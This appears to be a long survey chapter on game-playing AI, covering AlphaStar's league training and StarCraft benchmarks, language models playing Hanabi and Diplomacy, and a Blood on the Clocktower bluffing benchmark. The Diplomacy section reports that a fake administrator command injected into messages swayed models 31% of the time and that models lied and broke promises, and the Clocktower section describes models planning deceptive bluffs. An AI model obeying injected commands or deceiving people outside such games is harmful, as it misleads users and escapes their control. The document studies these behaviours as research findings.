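Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against an equal mixture of all earlier versions. If the first version plays rock and the second plays paper, the mixture is half of each. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, paper averages 0.5 against this mixture and scissors averages 0, so the agent learns paper again. Once the pool holds one rock and three papers, scissors averages 0.5 and paper only 0.25, so the agent switches to scissors. As the pool grows, the shares of the three moves approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. The mixture also converges to an equilibrium in other two-player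 zero-sum games.

In StarCraft II, armies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 blog post on the finished agent, gives the example of three Protoss units: the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal. An agent that stops using one kind of army because its current opponent can counter it may forget how to use that army and how to fight it. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, in which an agent plays against its own past versions, did not produce strong agents by itself, partly because the agent wastes many games on versions it already beats almost every time.

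### What AlphaStar sees and does

AlphaStar receives an overview map and a list of units instead of a screen image. The list includes details such as each unit's type and position, but omits enemy units hidden by the fog of war. Like a human player, AlphaStar has a camera that covers only part of the map, and it gets only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the camera's view.

Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. The neural network chooses these parts one after another, so that each can depend on the ones before. It might choose "move", then six Stalkers, then a spot near the enemy base, then a pause of 400 milliseconds. This replaces one choice among 10²⁶ possibilities with a series of choices among far fewer options, much as DipNet chose its Diplomacy orders one unit at a time.

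AlphaStar chooses how long to pause between actions, and it can't react during the pause, which averages 370 milliseconds. Processing and network delays add about 110 milliseconds. Its neural network has a memory because an enemy building seen by a scout disappears from the list of units it receives as input when the scout leaves.

### Copying human games

Training began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ratings kept by Blizzard, the game's publisher. One network for each race learned to predict what a player would do next. The researchers then trained these networks further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

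The networks also received a summary of the player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. One network can play many strategies, depending on the z it receives. The researchers left z blank in a tenth of the training examples, so the network also learned to play without z, as it later did against people.

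Human games matter because agents rarely discover new StarCraft II strategies by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first use flying units badly and lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. It would find out that flying units can be better only if it built them and used them skilfully over thousands of steps, which it is very unlikely to do by chance. Hanabi agents face a similar obstacle when they try out new signals.

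### Learning from wins and losses

In the next stage, the agents played one another and trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Two methods kept them from settling on a few strategies. The first penalised them for departing from the imitation network's choices, which is the human regularisation that later worked in Diplomacy. The second sometimes gave the main agents a strategy summary, z, from a random human game and extra reward for following it.

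An agent takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. AlphaStar therefore learns to predict the final result from each situation. This prediction uses the opponent's view as well as the agent's own, but only during training. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with the opponent's view won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

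A method that Vinyals and colleagues call the upgoing policy update prevents later mistakes from discrediting a good earlier decision. Leaving out z, it gives the action at step t the return

G_t = r_t + G_{t+1} if Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ≥ V(s_{t+1}), and G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) otherwise.

Here r_t is the reward, V is the predicted result from situation s, and Q is the predicted result after taking action a in s. As long as the agent's later actions are at least as good as expected, the earlier action gets credit for what actually happened. If the next action is worse than expected, the formula instead uses the prediction from just before that mistake. For example, an agent that builds a promising air force and then flies it into a trap can still learn that building it was a good idea. In the same kind of test, this update raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.

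### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve learning agents trained together in a league, alongside a growing pool of "players", which were frozen copies of those agents from earlier in training. All twelve started from the imitation networks but had different roles.

| Type | Number | Opponents | A copy joins the pool | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past players they can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
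| Main exploiters | 3, one per race | Main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiters | 6, two per race | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who practises one attack to help someone prepare for it. A main exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft II in general. It might find a risky early attack that works only because the current main agents defend too late. A frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the pool, and the main agents keep facing that attack until they can stop it. The exploiter then returns to its starting point and searches for another weakness. League exploiters search for strategies that no agent in the pool can beat.

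A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents can't learn much from them, so it plays half of its games against their older versions, preferably ones close to its own level.

### Choosing an opponent

When an agent A plays past players, the league draws opponent B from a set of candidates with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum covers every candidate C, and f turns A's win rate into a weight. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that often beat A. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest ones. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about equal strength, and the league uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

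If A beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, then with p = 2 the weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90.

| A's win rate against the player | Equal mixture | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule focuses training on an agent's weaknesses, even rare ones. Suppose an agent always beats 99 past players and always loses to the hundredth. Its average win rate is 99%, and if opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would meet the hundredth player in only one game out of 100. Under the first rule, it would play only that player until it started to win.

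Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles among Protoss players, meaning groups of three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they do not seem to have been returning to the same strategies.

The league ran for 44 days and created almost 900 players. Each of the twelve learning agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips and played 16,000 games at a time, for a total of 384 chips and 192,000 simultaneous games. A trained agent runs on a single consumer graphics card.

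### Results on Battle.net

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength. Its opponents had agreed to take part, but AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. After 44 days of league training, the agent for each race played 30 games.

| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
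| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the top league. The imitation networks alone averaged 3,699, above 84% of ranked players.

Being better than 99.8% of about 90,000 players still leaves roughly 180 who are stronger. To check their rating calculation, the researchers applied it to recent matches by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, and got 6,334. The Protoss agent was therefore roughly level with one professional. By Blizzard's formula, a player near the top of the scale, at about 7,000, would beat the Protoss agent about 90% of the time.

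The test also made it hard for opponents to study AlphaStar, because they usually played it only once and didn't know what it was. The researchers had to stop an earlier round after players identified the account. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly.

### Removing parts of the design

To see which parts of the training mattered, the researchers trained simpler agents for 10 billion steps each, on one map and only in Protoss-against-Protoss games. The table below gives their Elo ratings on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the built-in elite bot scores 603. From the third row on, each row adds one element to the row above.

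| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for straying from imitation | 1,400 |
| With strategy summaries (z) | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters in the league | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

Without human games, the agent rated below the built-in "very easy" bot, at 418. Longer training might have helped, but the gap is large. Training freely after imitation added only 84 points to imitation alone, while the lasting penalty added another 380. A lasting penalty also mattered more than a human starting point in Diplomacy, where it kept agents compatible with the other players. In StarCraft II, it mainly stops the agent from dropping strategies before mastering them.

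The exploiters' contribution is clearer when whole leagues play each other, each using the mix of players that is hardest to exploit. By this measure, a league of only main agents scored 6%, one with main exploiters added scored 35%, and one with both kinds of exploiter scored 62%.

An agent can have a high average rating even if it has forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. An agent trained only through self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that split its games between self-play and difficult past players. But against its most difficult past version, the self-play agent won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the other agent.

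### The dispute over speed and the camera

The Battle.net agent played under tighter limits than the version that made AlphaStar famous. In December 2018, that earlier version beat TLO 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss professionals, also 5–0. It played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. It also saw everything outside the fog of war at once without moving a camera.

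DeepMind's January 2019 blog post on these matches, *AlphaStar*, reports that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Many players disagreed, and DeepMind soon clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

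Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at when the bursts of rapid actions happened. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, giving precise commands to individual units. In 15 games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 during combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions in its games against MaNa.

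Korzekwa judged that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but thought the question was hard to settle. He had to decide by eye which actions belonged to a battle, and human players' bursts of actions mix urgent commands with routine ones. The measurements show fairly convincingly that AlphaStar had an advantage no human could match, but not whether it would have lost without that advantage.

In a live game in January, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to use the in-game camera. The camera may not have been the main reason it lost, because this version had trained for only seven days. Agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa in December.

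DeepMind then worked with professionals and Blizzard on new limits. The final AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, and moving the camera counted as an action. The game's counter can record up to three actions for each AlphaStar action, so these limits are not directly comparable with the figures above. On Battle.net, AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than its opponents but had much lower peaks, with a highest of 823 compared with 4,166 for the human players.

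In the simplified experiments, halving the limit lowered the agent's Elo rating by 4 points, and doubling it lowered the rating by 129. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may spend more of their training refining unit control and less of it learning strategy. The ratings are good evidence that the final agent didn't depend on its full speed, though the opponents in these experiments were programs.

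Some differences between AlphaStar and human players remained. AlphaStar never misreads the screen, it can select any group of units directly, and its unit list includes details that people have to remember or infer, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades. TLO, a co-author of the paper, thought the final version felt fair and its control was precise but not superhuman.

### Strategies that beat it

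MaNa won the live game in January by harassing AlphaStar's base, which AlphaStar repeatedly handled badly. Players who believed they had faced AlphaStar on Battle.net later that year shared recordings of similar mistakes. According to Korzekwa, the agent trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with a plan that was not working. The players were guessing that their opponent was AlphaStar, and these versions predated the final results. But MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses in the final version.

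Huang and colleagues studied the official recordings and found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. Some Grandmaster players beat it easily with unusual openings such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player quickly builds defensive cannons near the enemy base. Early scouting can reveal this attack before it happens.

To guard against such surprises, the designers had trained separate agents on 17 chosen strategies, including a cannon rush. The main agents steadily improved against these agents without training against them. However, a program's version of a strategy can differ from a person's in timing and position. The main agents can also only learn to beat attacks that some agent in the league has discovered. The league approximates an equilibrium among its own players, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a true equilibrium policy, which holds against every opponent.

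### Learning from recordings alone

Few research groups could afford to repeat this training, so Mathieu and colleagues created a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded human games. The agents play StarCraft II itself only during testing. The training set has about 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play.

Many standard methods failed, including Q-learning, which the Rainbow agent used in Hanabi and which won no games against the built-in "very hard" bot. One reason is that winning or losing is a poor measure of how well someone played when players differ so much in skill, because the loser of a professional game would easily beat the winner of a game between beginners. The successful methods began by training models to imitate people and predict who would win, then used those predictions to improve the imitator's choices while staying close to them.

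| Agent | Elo | Wins against the "very hard" bot |
|---|---|---|
| "Very hard" bot | 1,000 | 50% |
| Imitation only | 1,380 | 88% |
| Best agent trained on recordings | 1,578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation networks | 1,545 | 94% |
| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% |

The best new agent plays all three races with one network, while AlphaStar has a separate network for each, so the third and fourth rows are not exactly comparable. The gap between these rows and the last one is much larger than any difference this could make. Training on recordings can produce a competent player, but the final AlphaStar also practised against opponents that adapted to it, using several orders of magnitude more computing power.

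In a side result, an imitation agent with no memory beat the bot in 84% of games, while one with the kind of memory AlphaStar uses won only 70%. An agent with a newer type of memory won 89%, but only after twice as much training. An agent can apparently beat this bot without remembering what it saw while scouting, so a high win rate against it is poor evidence that an agent handles hidden information well.

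### Smaller leagues

The league is hard to scale down simply by running fewer games. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt it, but a single training period for an exploiter took more than 10 days on the team's hardware. When the team tried shorter periods, the exploiters stayed too weak to threaten the main agent and fell further behind as it improved.

Huang and colleagues saw a related problem in their own copy of AlphaStar, whose exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. Their agent, ROA-Star, gives some exploiters a particular strategy to work on. One kind starts from the latest main agent and refines a strategy that already wins often. The other starts from the imitation network and practises a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, in case the main agent has neglected something dangerous.

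ROA-Star also learns to scout. A second network estimates what the opponent has built out of sight, and H measures how wrong the estimate is. At time t, the agent earns

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t_min is the moment in the following 30 seconds when H is lowest. For a single building, H is −log of the probability that the network gives to the truth. If scouting raises that probability from 20% to 80%, H falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and the agent earns 1.39. It loses nothing when the estimate gets worse, because predictions naturally become harder as the game goes on.

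Huang and colleagues write that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar, but the difference is smaller in their own figures for one learning agent. ROA-Star ran 2,400 simultaneous games, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000, and processed 11,000 training steps per second, compared with 50,000. It used slightly more CPU cores than AlphaStar.

Huang and colleagues tested ROA-Star more thoroughly against strong players than DeepMind had tested AlphaStar. ROA-Star won 35 Protoss games and lost 30 against four professionals who ranked between 2nd and 39th in the world with that race. Three of the four played it 20 times each, which gave them a chance to learn its habits. The researchers call the agent superhuman, but an agent exactly as strong as its opponents might also win 35 of 65 games.

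### Battles with several agents on one side

StarCraft II has also become a test of cooperation. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, introduced in 2019, a separate agent controls each unit in a small battle, and the agents work together to defeat an army controlled by the game. They have no economy to manage. The agents can use information about the whole battle during training, but afterwards each must act on what its own unit observes. Li and colleagues note that this arrangement is usual for teams in video games.

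According to *SMAC-Hard* (2024), many methods now play the benchmark almost perfectly, but these results are misleading because the enemy army always follows much the same policy and agents learn to exploit its quirks. The paper's revised version lets the enemy mix several scripted strategies or learn through self-play, so a team has to prepare for more than one way of playing, as the main agents in AlphaStar's league did.

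## Language models as players of these games

AlphaStar, Diplodocus and the trained Hanabi agents each learned a single game. General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, can play all of these games without special training, as long as a program turns the position into text and the model's answer into a move.

Software called a harness connects the language model to the game. On each turn, it describes the position in words, usually lists the legal moves, and prompts the model to choose one. It then finds the move in the model's answer and enters it in the game. If the answer contains no legal move, the harness can prompt the model again or enter a default, such as "hold" in Diplomacy.

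A language model has access to information from earlier turns only if the harness includes it in the next prompt. Including everything is often impractical. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that in Hanabi games of more than 30 turns, a player's full record became too long for the models. Designers therefore have to choose between supplying a summary of the game and having the model keep its own notes.

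### Hanabi with three kinds of prompt

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models, from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, and all models played with the same shuffles. Teams that lost all three lives kept their points. The researchers compared three prompts, which differed mainly in how much of the deduction the harness did for the model.

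| Prompt | What the harness supplies | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The visible cards, tokens and discards, and what hints have directly told each player | What the hints rule out, and how to play well |
| Sherlock | The same, plus the colours and ranks each card could still have, strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities | What the discards rule out, and why a partner chose a hint |
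| Mycroft | The visible game, direct hints about the player's own cards, and the model's notes from its last turn | What every player knows, updated each turn |

Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a partner points out the red card. Watson records that the second card is red. Sherlock also records that the first card is not red. With Mycroft, the model has to work this out and write it down itself, or the information is lost.

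Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points even with Watson, while the other models averaged less than 10. Sherlock added about 2.7 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but only 0.6 for OpenAI's o4-mini. It lowered the scores of all but one of the non-reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 4.1 points.

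The best language models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25 in Hanabi. With Sherlock, Grok 3 Mini reached 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23, and the best trained agents score above 24.

Models don't necessarily use the extra information. In a side experiment, Grok 3 Mini played the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. With the prompt from an earlier benchmark, it averaged 14.5 points. Removing the list of possible cards raised the average to 15.4. The Sherlock prompt, which includes both the list and instructions to calculate with it, averaged 16.1. These gaps are small for ten games per prompt, but they suggest that the list alone didn't help.

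Four of the strongest models scored lower with Mycroft, where they had to track the game themselves, than with Sherlock. OpenAI's o3 lost about 1.2 points and Grok 3 Mini 2.1, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. The Sherlock scores therefore partly reflect help from the harness.

Ramesh and colleagues also tried mixed teams with the Mycroft prompt. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini produced a score between the two, with a gain of about 1.7 points in five-player games. Hanabi agents trained from scratch often score much worse when mixed in this way. Language models may do better because they were all trained on much the same human writing about the game, though this result comes from only one pair of models.

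### A small model trained on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok 3 Mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning helped much more, using about 6,000 examples from o3's games in which a language model had rated the possible moves. It raised the model's average from 4.8 to 12.3 points with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft, leaving it about 3 points below o4-mini in both cases.

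The training also helped outside Hanabi. In a group guessing game, ten copies of the model each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not how many others are playing or what they guessed. The share of games won within 50 rounds rose from 61% to 73%, and from 60.5% to 71.5% in a repeat of the test. With 200 games in each test, a gain of this size is unlikely to be luck.

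On questions about the order of events in long texts, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for the shortest texts and by 6.4 for the longest (from 37.2% to 43.6%). This fits the training, since Mycroft requires the model to track changes over time. Gains in following instructions were within the margin of error, and the share of competition mathematics problems solved at least once in ten tries stayed at 73.3%. The guessing result is the best evidence here that practice at Hanabi can improve cooperation elsewhere, but the winning teams consisted of identical copies, so it doesn't show that the model would cooperate better with unfamiliar partners.

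### Understanding why a partner gave a hint

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand one another's hints. Each time a model gave a hint in a five-player game, it wrote its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote what it thought the reason was. Another language model judged how well these statements matched.

In Hanabi, language models were better at working out why they had been given a hint than at predicting how a partner would interpret one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 on the first task and 68 on the second. Scores on the first task also correlated more strongly with the game score (0.76 compared with 0.58).

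Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting the partner's interpretation. The correlations only weakly support this, because a generally more capable model would probably do better on all three measures. Understanding a hint is also not enough to play well. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 for working out reasons and Qwen3-30B scored 73, but Llama averaged 1.8 points in the game and Qwen 4.9, when scores are converted to the usual 25-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, the best player, averaged 7.5, far below its scores in the study by Ramesh and colleagues.

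Good human players rely heavily on what hints imply. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, examined 425 two-player games from Hanab Live. For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the cards that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. A model could therefore do every calculation Sherlock asks for correctly and still choose worse cards than these players.

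### Newer models and unfamiliar partners

The 17 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. An earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, appeared in 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which have written Hanabi-playing programs that work well with unfamiliar partners. But more capable models don't always coordinate better when they choose each move themselves.

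*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination between language models in small games. One was the version of the cat-and-dog game in which the safe choice, giving up points to reveal the pet, leaves a total of 5. The prompt told the models to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners. Over 100 games with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75.

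The models often chose an arbitrary code and then called it natural. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. But when GPT-5.2 played Bob, it decided that a light naturally meant a dog. In another test, the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy, which should have made a shared code easier to find. GPT-5.2 then revealed the pet only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

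Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, almost always made the safe choice. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the pet more often when set to reason for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast both solved the cat-and-dog game when given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, scoring 5 every time. The same instruction lowered their scores in a ten-round version, where players have time to develop a code and use it. Without the instruction, Grok averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both spent points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

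Hayler and colleagues found similar misunderstandings in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. The player receiving a hint often assumed it should play every card the hint applied to, when the player giving the hint had meant something else. Such mistakes are less visible in the scores Ramesh and colleagues reported, because teams in that study kept their points after losing the last life.

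### Diplomacy without special training

Diplomacy requires much more text than Hanabi. In the harness by Duffy and colleagues, the model receives the position of every unit, the nearest enemies and unclaimed centres, the routes to them, the legal orders and the results of recent turns. It also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The models exchange public or private messages, then write their orders in standard notation. If an order is invalid or the model takes longer than 30 seconds, the harness tries again before ordering the unit to hold.

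To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. There were three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and games ended after 1925 at the latest. The score is

Score = Y_alive + C + W · (Y_max − Y_win),

where Y_alive is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived, and C is the number of centres it then held. W is 1 if it won and 0 otherwise, Y_max is the final year and Y_win is the year of the win. The published scores imply that years count from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with 12 centres therefore gets 25 + 12 = 37, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres gets 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

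| Model playing France | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the uncertainties are too large to rank the leaders. France earns 28 points just by surviving with its three starting centres, so Gemma achieved little more than that. None of these models is newer than mid-2025, and the test covers only one power against fairly weak opponents. It gives little evidence of how the models would do against people or Cicero.

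The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Some of these rejections stem from problems with the interface rather than with strategy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a model has less difficulty with the tool for submitting orders as it trains on what appears to be the same game.

Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, but this fell to 24.1% after the researchers told it, in increasingly forceful language, to attack. Under the most aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three.

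Messages may also have held strong models back. When the models couldn't talk, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies, and it did keep good relations with other powers even when it had a large army.

### Persuasion, promises and human habits

Duffy and colleagues also replayed single turns many times, which takes much less computation than playing full games. In one position, Mistral Small played every power except Turkey. All of them considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to improve those relationships. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command inserted in a message succeeded 31% of the time, because of a weakness in how the model follows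 instructions that has no equivalent among human players.

In Diplomacy, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average, according to an automated check of eight games per model. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to support a unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. Many of these failures, which the researchers call betrayals, may have been mistakes, because these models have trouble writing support orders correctly, while staying neutral takes no special order. The language model that judged the promises was also only moderately consistent across repeated runs.

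The December 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which linked negotiation tactics to gains in human games, also compared how people and models write. The researchers took 1,000 exchanges from human games and had three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters write the next reply. They then used an automated judge to check for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising.

All three models differed from people, and they were especially weak at sharing personal thoughts and reassuring their partners. The largest, Magistral, came closest to the human pattern. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information.

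Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns on which the player's position had improved. After training, the models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies was closer to people's, but large gaps remained in personal thoughts and reassurance. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models won more games. More humanlike messages might help in games with people, but copying the tone of successful players may not make the models as successful.

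### StarCraft: direct play

In StarCraft, the opponent keeps moving while a language model writes its answer. Researchers have built text-based harnesses for StarCraft II since at least 2024, when *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues) described one. Two newer tests use Brood War, an expansion of the original StarCraft that has the same three races as StarCraft II and similar demands.

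In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had coding agents play 171 matches against one another by sending commands to the game. OpenAI's Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games, and Claude Fable won 15 of 18. But Swerdlow judged that none played above beginner level, and that a beginner who rushed the enemy base with cannons would have beaten them all.

The winning Astra averaged 12.6 actions per minute, far fewer than a professional. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based and lost units while reasoning. In one match, Grok 4.6 wrote more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes, and never built a fighting unit. Newer models took better account of the time reasoning takes, though they sometimes made the same mistake.

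OpenAI's agents often sent a single worker to harass the enemy base. This worked surprisingly well, because the opponent could spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. The agents were much worse at building up an economy and an army. Some split the economy, production and fighting among separate copies of the model. These copies hardly communicated, so the one in charge of fighting sent each new unit to attack alone while the others were planning a larger army. The copies worked together much better when Swerdlow helped direct them.

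### StarCraft: writing a bot

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program that plays for it. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, October 2026), each model gets one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss in Brood War. The model starts with a bot that only gathers minerals, the code of three demonstration bots, and libraries for simulating battles and analysing maps. During the hour, it can play practice games, study their records and revise its code, but it has no internet access.

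Each model does this five times. Every finished bot plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten competitive bots written by people and three demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average win rate. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37% and 39% of their games. But even Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the three strongest human-written bots.

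The two tests use different opponents, so their win rates aren't comparable. Still, a program that wins more than a third of its games against mostly competitive bots clearly plays at a higher level than Swerdlow saw. The model does its reasoning before the match, so the bot can react immediately. The same models may therefore look either hopeless or fairly competent at StarCraft, depending on what they have to produce for the test.

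Practice also seems to matter. Models that played more practice games against the strongest opponents generally scored higher, even though they lost those games at first. Fable was an exception, since it practised almost entirely against weaker bots. Luck affects the results too. Argon's best and worst bots were 18 percentage points apart.

Astra and Opus 5.5 had nearly tied for first place three weeks earlier in the first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, September 2026). In that version, all models used the same harness at a high reasoning setting. In October, each used its own company's coding tool at the highest setting available. The scoring had also changed, so it isn't clear why Astra pulled ahead. An hour is short for a task like this, and McPheeters plans versions that give the models much longer.

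### Hidden teams and bluffing

Blood on the Clocktower combines secret cooperation with open argument. Like Werewolf and Mafia, it divides players into a good team and an evil one. The evil players know one another, but the good players don't know whom to trust. One evil player, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night, and each day everyone votes on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon in time. Most roles have special powers, some of which give players information that may be false.

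The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, each between a good team made up of copies of one model and an evil team made up of copies of another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of their games.

In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One of its teammates, whose power would keep working after death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power that confirmed the teammate had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and evil won.

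In another game, the good players correctly identified the Demon, played by Claude Opus 5.5. An evil teammate, who would become the new Demon if he died, joined the calls to execute him. She also proposed that if the game continued afterwards, the group should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and the evil team would win if he was executed, but he agreed to the plan.

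The evil players planned these bluffs in private messages or reasoning before carrying them out in public. Such planning is harder to establish in Cicero's case. But Patel chose the examples for their ingenuity, so they don't show how often models manage such plans. No people took part, and the teammates were copies of the same model, which may have made it easier to keep their stories consistent.

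## What is built for one game and what carries over

A general language model that plays Hanabi can also play Diplomacy once someone writes a harness for the new game. AlphaStar's networks don't carry over even within StarCraft II, because each race has its own network.

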